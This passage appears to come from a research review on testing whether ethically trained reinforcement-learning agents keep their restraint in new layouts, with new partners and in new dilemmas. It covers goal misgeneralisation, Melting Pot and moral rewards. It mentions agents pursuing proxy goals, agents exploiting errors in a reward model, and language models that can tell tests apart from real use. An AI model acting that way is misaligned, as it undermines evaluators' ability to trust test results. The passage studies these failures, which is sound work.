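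Her delivery robot, trained by ethical embedding, did not have this property. In one layout, it rescued all 877 people who fell into the water during 1,000 test episodes. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the same robot rescued only 61 of 791. The duty to rescue had not changed, but a safety case based on the first result would have been badly wrong about the second layout.

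In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) argue that agents trained on moral rewards can't properly justify what they do, because they rely only on estimates of which action will earn the most reward. They propose giving the agent rules that link facts to duties, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and an order of priority for when duties conflict. A moral judge, who could be a person, corrects the agent by telling it what it should have done and why. The agent may then take only actions that fit its duties.

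Dargasz built a reason-based agent, and it also failed when she moved the dangerous spot. It had rescued 536 of 537 people in the original layout, but only 99 of 396 in the new one. Its rule still required a rescue, but the neural network that carried out rescues kept heading for the old spot. In another test, she took a person who was blocking one bridge and put them on the other. The reason-based agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with 195 for the reward-trained agent.

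The reason-based design made the first failure easier to repair, because Dargasz had to retrain the rescue network rather than the whole agent. She thinks training on more varied layouts could have prevented failures of this kind. An agent with explicit reasons still needs to be tested under changed conditions.

### Copying people or building in a principle

If designers shouldn't rely on their own moral judgements, they could have agents learn from how people behave. The main philosophical objection goes back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) illustrates the mistake with the inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

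Kim and colleagues apply this to machines that imitate people. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from Twitter users and soon repeated racist and misogynistic remarks. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but they suggest that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had chosen good examples, relying on an ethical principle they hadn't stated.

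Kim and colleagues agree that adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Designers can leave out the bad examples, but then the norms come from the designers' own principles, which they should state and defend. Learning from professional ethicists doesn't solve the problem either, since the experts disagree and nobody can check their reliability without an independent standard.

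*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the argument to newer methods, including training language models on human feedback. On this view, more data about what people chose can't establish what they ought to have chosen, and even the assumption that human values take the form of a single score to be maximised is a moral commitment.

Woodgate and colleagues cite the same argument as their reason for building in the maximin sanction. Copying human behaviour is especially risky with shared resources, where ordinary behaviour is often the problem. An agent that learned from people overfishing a lake would learn to overfish too.

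But the argument doesn't show that maximin is the right principle. A utilitarian would let the worst-off gardener lose a few berries if the others gained many more, and Hume's point doesn't rule this out. It doesn't rule out learning facts from people either. Kim and colleagues think that principles should set the conditions for acting ethically, and that observation should establish whether those conditions hold. For instance, a principle might forbid taking what belongs to others, but an agent would still have to learn whether the local gardeners regard fallen apples as anyone's property.

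Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) make a fuller case for learning in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. Rules can't cover every situation, and they may conflict. "Do no harm" is hard to define for a robot because harm means different things in different places. People also have preferences they can't easily put into words, but an agent can learn from their feedback. Developers have used human feedback to make language models less toxic without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. An agent that keeps learning can also adapt as a society's views change.

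Tennant and colleagues favour stating a moral principle and letting the agent learn from experience how to follow it, which is how the maximin agents already work. They don't recommend having agents learn only from people, because this offers no guarantees, needs a lot of data and can go wrong if someone tampers with the examples.

### What people call respectful

Designers may want to know whether people agree on what respect for others requires. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) studied this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, using a simulation on a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and garbage. The grid was divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. Participants judged whether one agent behaved respectfully. That agent earned a reward for picking apples but not for collecting garbage. Of the other three agents, two stood still and one moved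 around.

The 21 participants, all recruited at the University of Waterloo in Canada, first discussed examples of the agent's behaviour with a system based on the language model GPT-3.5. The system's messages listed features of the behaviour that might matter to the participant, suggested others and asked for a response. Each participant then labelled the same 50 scenarios as respectful or disrespectful and took part in an interview.

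The participants' labels agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). From the conversations, Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants used to judge respect. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and one participant considered nothing else. Three others each used seven features. Some participants looked at the order of events, such as whether the agent collected garbage before picking apples. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features.

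Blair and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting a participant's labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful scenarios, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Model | What it learned from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | Four examples and the participant's full conversation | 68% |
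| Language model without reflective dialogue | Four examples with the participant's explanations | 59% |
| Individual neural network | 30 labels from the participant | 59% |
| Pooled neural network | 30 labels from each of the 21 participants | 48% |

The pooled network had 21 times as much data as an individual network but did no better than guessing. Blair and colleagues conclude that the participants had fundamentally different ideas of respect, and that the disagreement wasn't just noise. The individual networks support this, since they learned something about each person that the pooled network did not learn.

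Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the participants agreed more than chance would predict, so a model that had learned the majority view should have beaten guessing. They all labelled the same scenarios, so pooling their labels added few, if any, new situations to learn from. The network may also have been unable to pick out the features their judgements shared. Some of the disagreement may have come from people judging inconsistently, which researchers could measure by asking them to label the same scenarios twice.

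Pooling worked much better in a second study, in which nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The participants agreed more often, with a kappa of 0.460. A pooled network predicted 77% of the choices, almost as many as the individual networks did (79%). When the networks learned from images instead of lists of features, the pooled network predicted 77% and the individual networks 67%. How much people disagree therefore seems to depend on the question, although both groups were small and came from a single university.

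Participants also changed their minds during the orchard study. Many began with a simple idea, such as staying within a boundary, and added to it after seeing difficult examples or the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, but it also means the system helped shape the opinions it was meant to learn. Even the best model was wrong about a third of the time by this measure, and an agent trained to maximise the model's approval could learn to exploit those errors.

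The results mean that the number of violations counted in a harvesting simulation depends on whose definition of respect its designers use. An agent that never leaves its own orchard would fully satisfy one participant, while others might object that it ignored the garbage. Blair and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each person so that designers can decide openly how to combine them, for example by giving priority to those whose views would otherwise count least. Designers need a moral principle to make that decision, and they can't get one from the participants' labels.

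## What a test of transfer must show

A test of transfer must distinguish between the rules an agent could have learned in training. Suppose that by the end of training, an agent in a simulated garden respects its neighbours in every episode, by its designers' definition of respect. Several rules could produce this behaviour, and some of them would lead the agent to strip the neighbours' trees in a slightly different garden.

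### Three gardeners that act alike

Imagine three agents that train separately in gardens with red and green apples. The agents can eat both kinds, but their neighbours can eat only red ones. Red apples always grow inside fences and green ones in the open, the neighbours are always hungry, and an agent loses a point for every red apple it picks. By the end of training, none of the three picks red apples, but they have learned different rules:

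- The needs agent leaves any food that a hungry neighbour could eat.
- The fence agent leaves anything inside a fence.
- The penalty agent leaves red apples, because picking them cost it points.

All three have zero violations and the same harvest. A thousand more episodes in such gardens wouldn't reveal a difference, because hunger, fences and red apples always occur together. The designers need gardens where each sometimes occurs without the others.

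| Test garden | Needs agent | Fence agent | Penalty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apples in the open, hungry neighbours | Leaves them | Takes them | Leaves them |
| Red apples inside fences, neighbours with full stores | Takes them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Pears in the open, hungry neighbours who can eat pears | Leaves them | Takes them | Takes them |

The two gardens with red apples are enough to tell the three agents apart. When the neighbours have full stores, only the needs agent picks, so ranking the agents by how many red apples they take would make it look like the worst of the three. People who judge respect by whether an agent stays in its own orchard might agree with that ranking, so the designers have to decide beforehand what conduct they are looking for.

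The test can't distinguish between rules that predict the same conduct in every test garden. If hungry neighbours happen to move slowly in all of the gardens, an agent that leaves food near slow-moving gardeners will match the needs agent in every row of the table.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training condition. They prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside those conditions. Their main subject is whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly, but this result applies to any goal. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible. Real learning algorithms favour some rules over others, and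 experiments can show which.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. Throughout training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

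Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The fence agent misgeneralises its goal when it finds red apples in the open, because it harvests them efficiently while its neighbours go hungry.

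The agent could also have been running to the end to reach the wall beside the coin's usual position. To check, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a researcher who read only the estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

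The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of what the agent is pursuing. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent in a garden can likewise leave enough for its neighbours by accident, perhaps because it is slow.

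### Which rule an agent learns

It is hard to predict which feature of the training environment an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

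Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that never appeared in training. They then gave every object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. An agent in an unfamiliar garden may therefore act consistently on preferences that nobody meant to teach it.

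The goals that agents learned in their first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the new goal was unrelated. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agents' final preferences considerably. If restraint works the same way, an agent that first learns to harvest selfishly may keep some of that tendency after ethical training, and one that first learns restraint may keep some of it through later training on apples alone. This is a conjecture, because the mazes contained no other agents.

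Similar habits appear in a language model that was never trained on the maze it was tested in. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door, but keys that served no purpose also influenced its route. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data.

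### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents could find the coin anywhere even when its position varied only within the rightmost 20% of each level.

Other games need more variety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the substitute goal there can lose reward under the true one. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. The mouse kept going to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough. Their proof relies on the observation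 that if 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent with the wrong goal may lose only 1% of the available reward, and training may end before it corrects so small a loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on the levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it meets more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions usually did better than ordinary training, but they could fail when distinguishing levels were very rare, and one did worse in a game with keys and chests because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong.

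All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which it isn't in the garden example. If the designers add training gardens where the neighbours have full stores but keep the penalty for red apples, the needs agent loses points for taking surplus apples even though this harms no one, so training would favour the penalty agent. More varied training levels correct a wrong lesson learned from a good reward, but they can also make an agent follow a badly written reward more closely.

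### Levels of transfer

Tests of transfer differ in how far they depart from training. The five levels below run roughly from easiest to hardest, though an agent can pass a harder one and fail an easier one.

The first test is to run the trained agent in new random layouts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on this kind of test, in which a trained policy has to work in situations it didn't encounter in training. Passing shows that the agent hasn't memorised a map, but it doesn't distinguish between the three gardeners, because a program that always draws fences around red apples will also draw them in the new layouts. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would pass on any number of new levels as long as the coin was at the right.

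If an agent passes a test with new partners, its cooperation doesn't depend on private conventions, such as which of two agents always gives way. Researchers need to test this separately from new layouts. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reported that training on varied layouts also helped agents work with unfamiliar partners. But in a foraging game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained that way coped well with new goal locations but performed worse with a new partner. Only agents trained with a varied population of partners and on varied layouts handled both changes together.

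The partners should also come from more than one source. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested agents with unseen partners from four training procedures. For two common methods, performance depended on whether the new partners came from the same procedure as the agent's training partners. Melting Pot, an existing test protocol, supplies background populations for such tests. Passing with very varied partners still wouldn't show that an agent is concerned for them, since the penalty agent leaves red apples no matter who is nearby.

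Researchers can also change how scarce the resource is or how much the agent gains by taking it. If they halve the number of green apples, the agent gives up more by leaving the red ones. A pass shows that the agent's restraint survives that loss, but not whether it would survive a larger one or why the agent holds back. The fence and penalty agents might pass more reliably than the needs agent, since their rules don't depend on anyone's hunger. To define a pass, the designers also have to decide whether a starving agent would do wrong by taking an apple.

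A different dilemma with the same moral point is a much better test of what the agent responds to. For example, the agents might share a well, where each bucket taken leaves less water for thirsty neighbours. Avoiding fences or red apples would not help there, so an agent that still leaves enough water has probably learned something about need. That may hold only where need calls for restraint, and the agent might still refuse to give anything away. A failure is harder to interpret, because a network that has seen only apples may not recognise a well or a thirsty neighbour.

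The hardest level of transfer is to a different medium or the real world. A policy that reads the squares of a grid can't manage a real allotment without new sensors and ways to act. Language models can take a dilemma in many forms, but some can distinguish tests from real use. Passing a test on a real allotment would be direct evidence of how the agent behaves there with those people, but it wouldn't establish the agent's reasons or predict what it would do at a fishery.

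*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) also proves a limit on what past conduct can establish. It considers an agent that acts optimally according to its own model of the world and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. If an observer knows how the agent behaved in training, and knows that conditions have since changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision the agent might now make. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities if the observer knows what the change is.

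Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it considers its own decisions fair, meaning that it expects a person would do equally well if they belonged to a different group. These results allow for every internal model that fits the observations, including very strange ones, so actual agents may be more predictable, as Brown and Young's were.

### Controls

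A pass can have explanations other than regard for others. Six controls help to exclude them:

- An agent trained without the ethical reward should take the same tests. If it also leaves enough for the neighbours, the ethical training may have made no difference.
- The selfish option must still be tempting. Singh and colleagues found that agents allowed four kills per episode earned no more than agents allowed one, and they infer that most of the temptation lay in the first kill. A test that begins after the first kill might then show very little about restraint.
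- Researchers should freeze learning during the main test, then repeat it with learning switched on and the ethical reward removed. The frozen test shows what the agent has already learned, and the other shows how long its restraint lasts once restraint no longer earns anything. In the 2023 replication of *CoinRun*, a second agent learned to go for the coin, but it kept learning in the test levels, although without any reward information. That is a weaker result than transfer with frozen learning.
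- Researchers should hide information about others' welfare from the agent and see whether its conduct changes. The needs agent should become less accurate when it can't see who is hungry, while the fence and penalty agents should carry on as before.
- Competence needs its own measure. An agent that wanders about lost takes nothing from anyone. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that ran past the coin. In a garden, researchers could check how much the agent harvests when it is alone.
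- Researchers should fix the test cases and the expected results in advance, as in the table of test gardens. If they keep adjusting the agent until it passes, the test gardens have become training gardens.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play ten rounds of a game in which they could pay into a common fund. Some groups included programmed players that always gave everything. The agents then played a single round with nine strangers and no programmed givers, and most reverted to self-interest. This is good evidence that their cooperation depended on the original setting. But the partners, the length of the game and the agents' record of past contributions all changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

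### The statistics of a clean record

Suppose an agent passes every episode of a test. If its true chance of a violation in any episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With 2,400 episodes without a violation, roughly the number in each of Singh and colleagues' settings, the bound is 3/2,400, or 1 in 800. An agent with that violation rate would commit violations in about 12 of its next 10,000 episodes.

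The record must contain no violations at all. In the No Killing dilemma, Singh and colleagues report the share of episodes with a violation as 0.00 for their strictest agents, but this figure is rounded, since they also report 6.4 violations per million steps. Three agents ran for about 262,000 steps each, which implies about five violations in total. If those fell in five different episodes, the upper bound on the share of episodes with a violation would be about 1 in 230 rather than 1 in 800.

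Episodes from only a few trained agents are also not independent evidence about a training method. Singh and colleagues' 2,400 episodes came from three training runs. Even if all three had produced a well-behaved agent, the method could still fail in up to 63% of training runs, by the exact version of the same calculation. With ten good runs out of ten, the bound falls to 26%. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* used ten independently trained agents for each method because a single run can't separate the method's effect from luck.

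An upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should combine the data with what they already know and report the whole range of plausible rates, because a deliberately cautious figure can distort later decisions. For example, a designer who has seen similar agents fail in new gardens has reason to expect a higher failure rate than one who has seen them succeed.

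Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the sample. If all 2,400 gardens have fences around the red apples, the fence agent will have a clean record, but the bound will not apply to gardens without fences. If 1% of the gardens have no fences, only 24 of the 2,400 episodes test the agent without them, and a clean record in those 24 is compatible with a violation rate of about 12%. To lower the bound to 1 in 800 for gardens without fences, researchers would need 2,400 clean episodes in such gardens.

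## Tests with unfamiliar partners and changed resource conditions

An agent that has only harvested beside its training partners may depend on their habits. Melting Pot, a set of test games that DeepMind released in 2021, checks for this by keeping a game's map and rules and replacing some of the players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, chose this approach partly because a new partner changes an agent's environment and takes far less work to train than a new game takes to build.

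### The Melting Pot protocol

The substrate is the map and rules. A scenario is a substrate plus a background population, and agents encounter scenarios only during testing.

1. Researchers train a group of agents in the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like.
2. The designers of the test separately train the background players. They choose a behaviour, write a reward that should produce it, and reject any player that doesn't behave as intended. One background player in Clean Up cleans the river only while others are cleaning.
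3. The designers fill some places in the game with tested agents and the rest with background players. The tested agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.
4. The agents play without any further learning.
5. The score is the average return of the m tested agents, (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ, which the designers rescale so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1.

The designers draw the tested agents at random from the trained group, so a group with a fixed division of labour tends to do badly. If one agent always cleans and the others always eat, the draw may produce only eaters. Another mode, called universalization, fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. In one of the Clean Up groups that Willis and colleagues trained, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received a share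 of the others' rewards. Seven copies of this agent would clean the river but pick no apples, so they would have no rewards to share.

The score excludes the background players' returns. If two visitors pick 30 apples each and leave none for five background players, the visitors score 30 before rescaling, but they score only 20 if all seven players pick 20 each. A high score is therefore evidence that agents can do well for themselves among strangers, but not that they treat strangers well. Leibo and colleagues suggest the background players' average return as a secondary measure.

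### Agents with a shared reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and tested them in about 85 scenarios. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which each agent learned from the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best together but a lone cooperator gets little, two of the three prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random in the test. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

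In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Background players also earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, although the prosocial agents had never received a share of those players' rewards. This result bears most directly on regard for others, but it could also be explained by exploitation, since an agent that is easy to exploit raises the return of whoever exploits it. In one game, background players gained a lot from prosocial visitors but their earnings became slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a visitor to cooperate with or exploit.

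*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The selfish agents again did better overall. Prosocial agents did best in the open orchard and in a version where two players must defend a room of apple trees together, and they were still the only ones to beat random play in Clean Up. Pooled rewards thus helped in the open orchard and in Clean Up, even with unfamiliar partners.

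These results come from the standard algorithms of 2021 and 2022, which the researchers did not tune carefully, so they don't show what current methods could achieve. The rescaled scores can also mislead. In a game called Coins, random players did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. For some scenarios, including one in Clean Up, the agents meant to mark the top of the scale, which had trained selfishly on the test scenario itself, did no better than random players.

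### Ability profiles from the contest

A later contest used the same protocol, with 23 teams and 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the winners had won by cooperating well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made on a player, from a list of 16 that included reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, which left seven. Not all of these are prosocial in the ordinary sense, since they include time pressure and being a visitor.

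For each contest entry, a statistical model estimated an ability for each of the seven demands and one "base chance", all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and its base chance if not. An entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5 should score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with no demands, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one that demands only reciprocity.

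High-scoring entries had much higher base chances of success, so they did especially well in scenarios that made none of the seven demands. Some low-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions than some high-scoring ones. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. The organisers had reported that the winner used a hand-written policy for each substrate.

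The second finding is weaker than it looks because of how the model defines ability. Suppose entry A scores 0.70 without demands and 0.45 when reciprocity is needed, while entry B scores 0.30 in both cases. The model then gives A a reciprocity ability of about 0.61 and B one of about 0.84, even though A scored higher when reciprocity was needed. The estimate reflects how far an entry's score falls when a demand appears, and a score that is low everywhere can't fall much. The analysis is good evidence that a high contest score doesn't imply prosocial ability, but poor evidence that the low scorers were more cooperative.

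Tešić and colleagues also note that some of the demands appear in only a few scenarios. This may be why the entries hardly differed in their estimated abilities for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure.

### Moral agents in mixed populations

Prosocial agents did badly in some Melting Pot games because defectors exploited them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for several kinds of moral reward. They used matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect and a table gives the payoffs. These games have no map and no resource stock, so they can show which agents exploit others but not whether agents avoid depleting a shared resource.

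The moral agents learned only from the moral rewards below, as if the ethical weight were so large that their own payoffs no longer counted.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
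| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

A fifth type combined equality and kindness in equal parts. Every pair of types played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

A selfish learner exploited the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents in every run. The utilitarian agent cooperated even with a defector because this gave the two players a higher total payoff (1 + 4 = 5) than defecting (2 + 2 = 4), although its own payoff of 1 was the lowest in the game. The equality agent's reward was 0.4 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for defecting too, so it avoided exploitation by defecting. It was slow to learn to cooperate with the other moral agents and exploited them in 15–20% of runs, but with longer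 training it gradually became fully cooperative towards them.

The deontological agent's steady cooperation with a defector may be partly an accident of the program. The agent loses nothing by defecting against a partner that has just defected, so cooperating and defecting are worth the same to it, and its choice probably depends on how the program breaks ties. A reward that also favoured answering defection with defection might have protected the agent.

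Exploitation was less common when the payoffs changed. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish learners exploited the same four types in 56–57% of runs. In Stag Hunt, they did so in at most 43%.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then put 16 agents together and let each choose its partners after seeing what everyone had done in their last game. The nine types were a selfish agent, the first four moral agents and an antisocial opposite of each moral agent. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. The agents played only the prisoner's dilemma.

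Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of players cooperating by the end and comparatively good outcomes for the worse-off player in each pair. But 11 of the 16 agents in these populations (69%) were prosocial types, so the 70% figure is not evidence that cooperation had spread to the others. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training.

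A deontological majority did worse, with 60% cooperation, because its members preferred to play against defectors. An agent that is penalised only for defecting against cooperators can avoid the penalty by never playing with one. The deontological agents thus kept the rule against betraying cooperators, but the population as a whole suffered. The antisocial agents they chose as partners exploited them, leaving them with the lowest game payoffs of any type.

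When most of the population were equality agents, the selfish agent cooperated close to 40% of the time, more than in any other population. Equality agents mostly match what their partner does, which gives a selfish partner some reason to cooperate. However, they reached equal payoffs as often through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation.

The two studies show that several plausible moral rewards give an agent no protection against a partner that learns to exploit it. All the agents kept learning while they played, so the studies don't test whether a finished policy transfers.

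### Norms learned from punishment

Agents can also acquire rules from one another. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), foraging agents had to learn to avoid a berry that poisoned them only after a delay. They learned this better when eating the berry was taboo and other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised overall returns further, probably by giving the agents more practice in enforcing and obeying rules.

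The researchers chose the taboos in that experiment, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let groups develop their own. In their main game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers. In the version Agapiou and colleagues describe, a field of 348 plants of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and planting earns nothing, so they have to agree on a colour and then share the work.

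An agent can fire a beam that freezes another for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterwards. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted, or turns grey if it has been eating, so the others can see what it has been doing. Vinitsky and colleagues gave every agent a public record of who had fired at whom and who had chosen not to fire. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent received a bonus for firing when the classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it didn't.

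Over 20 runs, these groups planted on average more than half the field in one colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. They fired about as often as the ordinary learners, so the improvement came from a change in whom they fired at. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The classifier reinforces whatever the group punished early in training, whether or not the resulting norm benefits anyone. In a second game, about cleaning a river, agents that could learn only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

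An agent that plants red to avoid being shot at by the others is like the gardener that leaves red apples only because it loses points for picking them. Researchers could test whether the agent has adopted the norm by disabling the beam after training and seeing whether it keeps planting red. Neither existing result shows that agents keep complying once punishment stops, because Vinitsky and colleagues left the beam on and the benefits that Köster and colleagues report come from taboos that other agents punish.

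The learned behaviour might not last if the classifier keeps training. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they continued, the group's return rose early and then fell quickly. One explanation they offer is that once agents had given up a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped labelling it as disapproved, so the behaviour came back. They couldn't confirm this. Agents may instead have still been firing at cooperators by accident, which trained the classifier to label this as approved.

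### How much concern each dilemma requires

Even without hostile partners, an agent that cares enough about others to cooperate in one dilemma may not care enough in the next. Willis and colleagues measured the difference by making agents share their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ

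where the sum runs over the other agents. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which agents still learn to cooperate fully. With seven agents, it can't be lower than 1/7, or 0.14, where all rewards are fully pooled.

The researchers started with groups that had learned to be selfish and lowered s in stages, training five groups for each game. In the orchard, the average harvest was 295 apples at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, and sharing more brought no further gain. They therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for the orchard, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At s = 0.29, an agent gets 0.29 for an apple it picks and about 0.12 for one another agent picks. Cooperation in the orchard therefore required each agent to value another's apple at about 40% of its own, compared with about 50% in Clean Up.

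These thresholds, like the ethical weights in the donation-box game, are specific to particular games, and they also depend on the agents' history. Agents that had only harvested alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than those that started out in selfish groups, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues retrained the agents at every step and in each game, so the thresholds don't show whether concern learned in the orchard game would carry over to the river game. The researchers leave the effect of greater scarcity to future work.

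They ran one test with fixed policies and unfamiliar partners, mixing cooperators from one training run with defectors from another. In the orchard, the total harvest rose with every defector replaced by a cooperator, which suggests that the cooperators still showed some restraint among strangers. But an agent always earned more by defecting, however many of the others cooperated.

### Rewards and environments that change

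If agents reward or penalise each other to sustain cooperation, the size of these incentives must suit the game's payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. MATE, an earlier method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed size, works here if a token is worth at least 1. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the token must be worth at least 10, even though the dilemma is otherwise the same.

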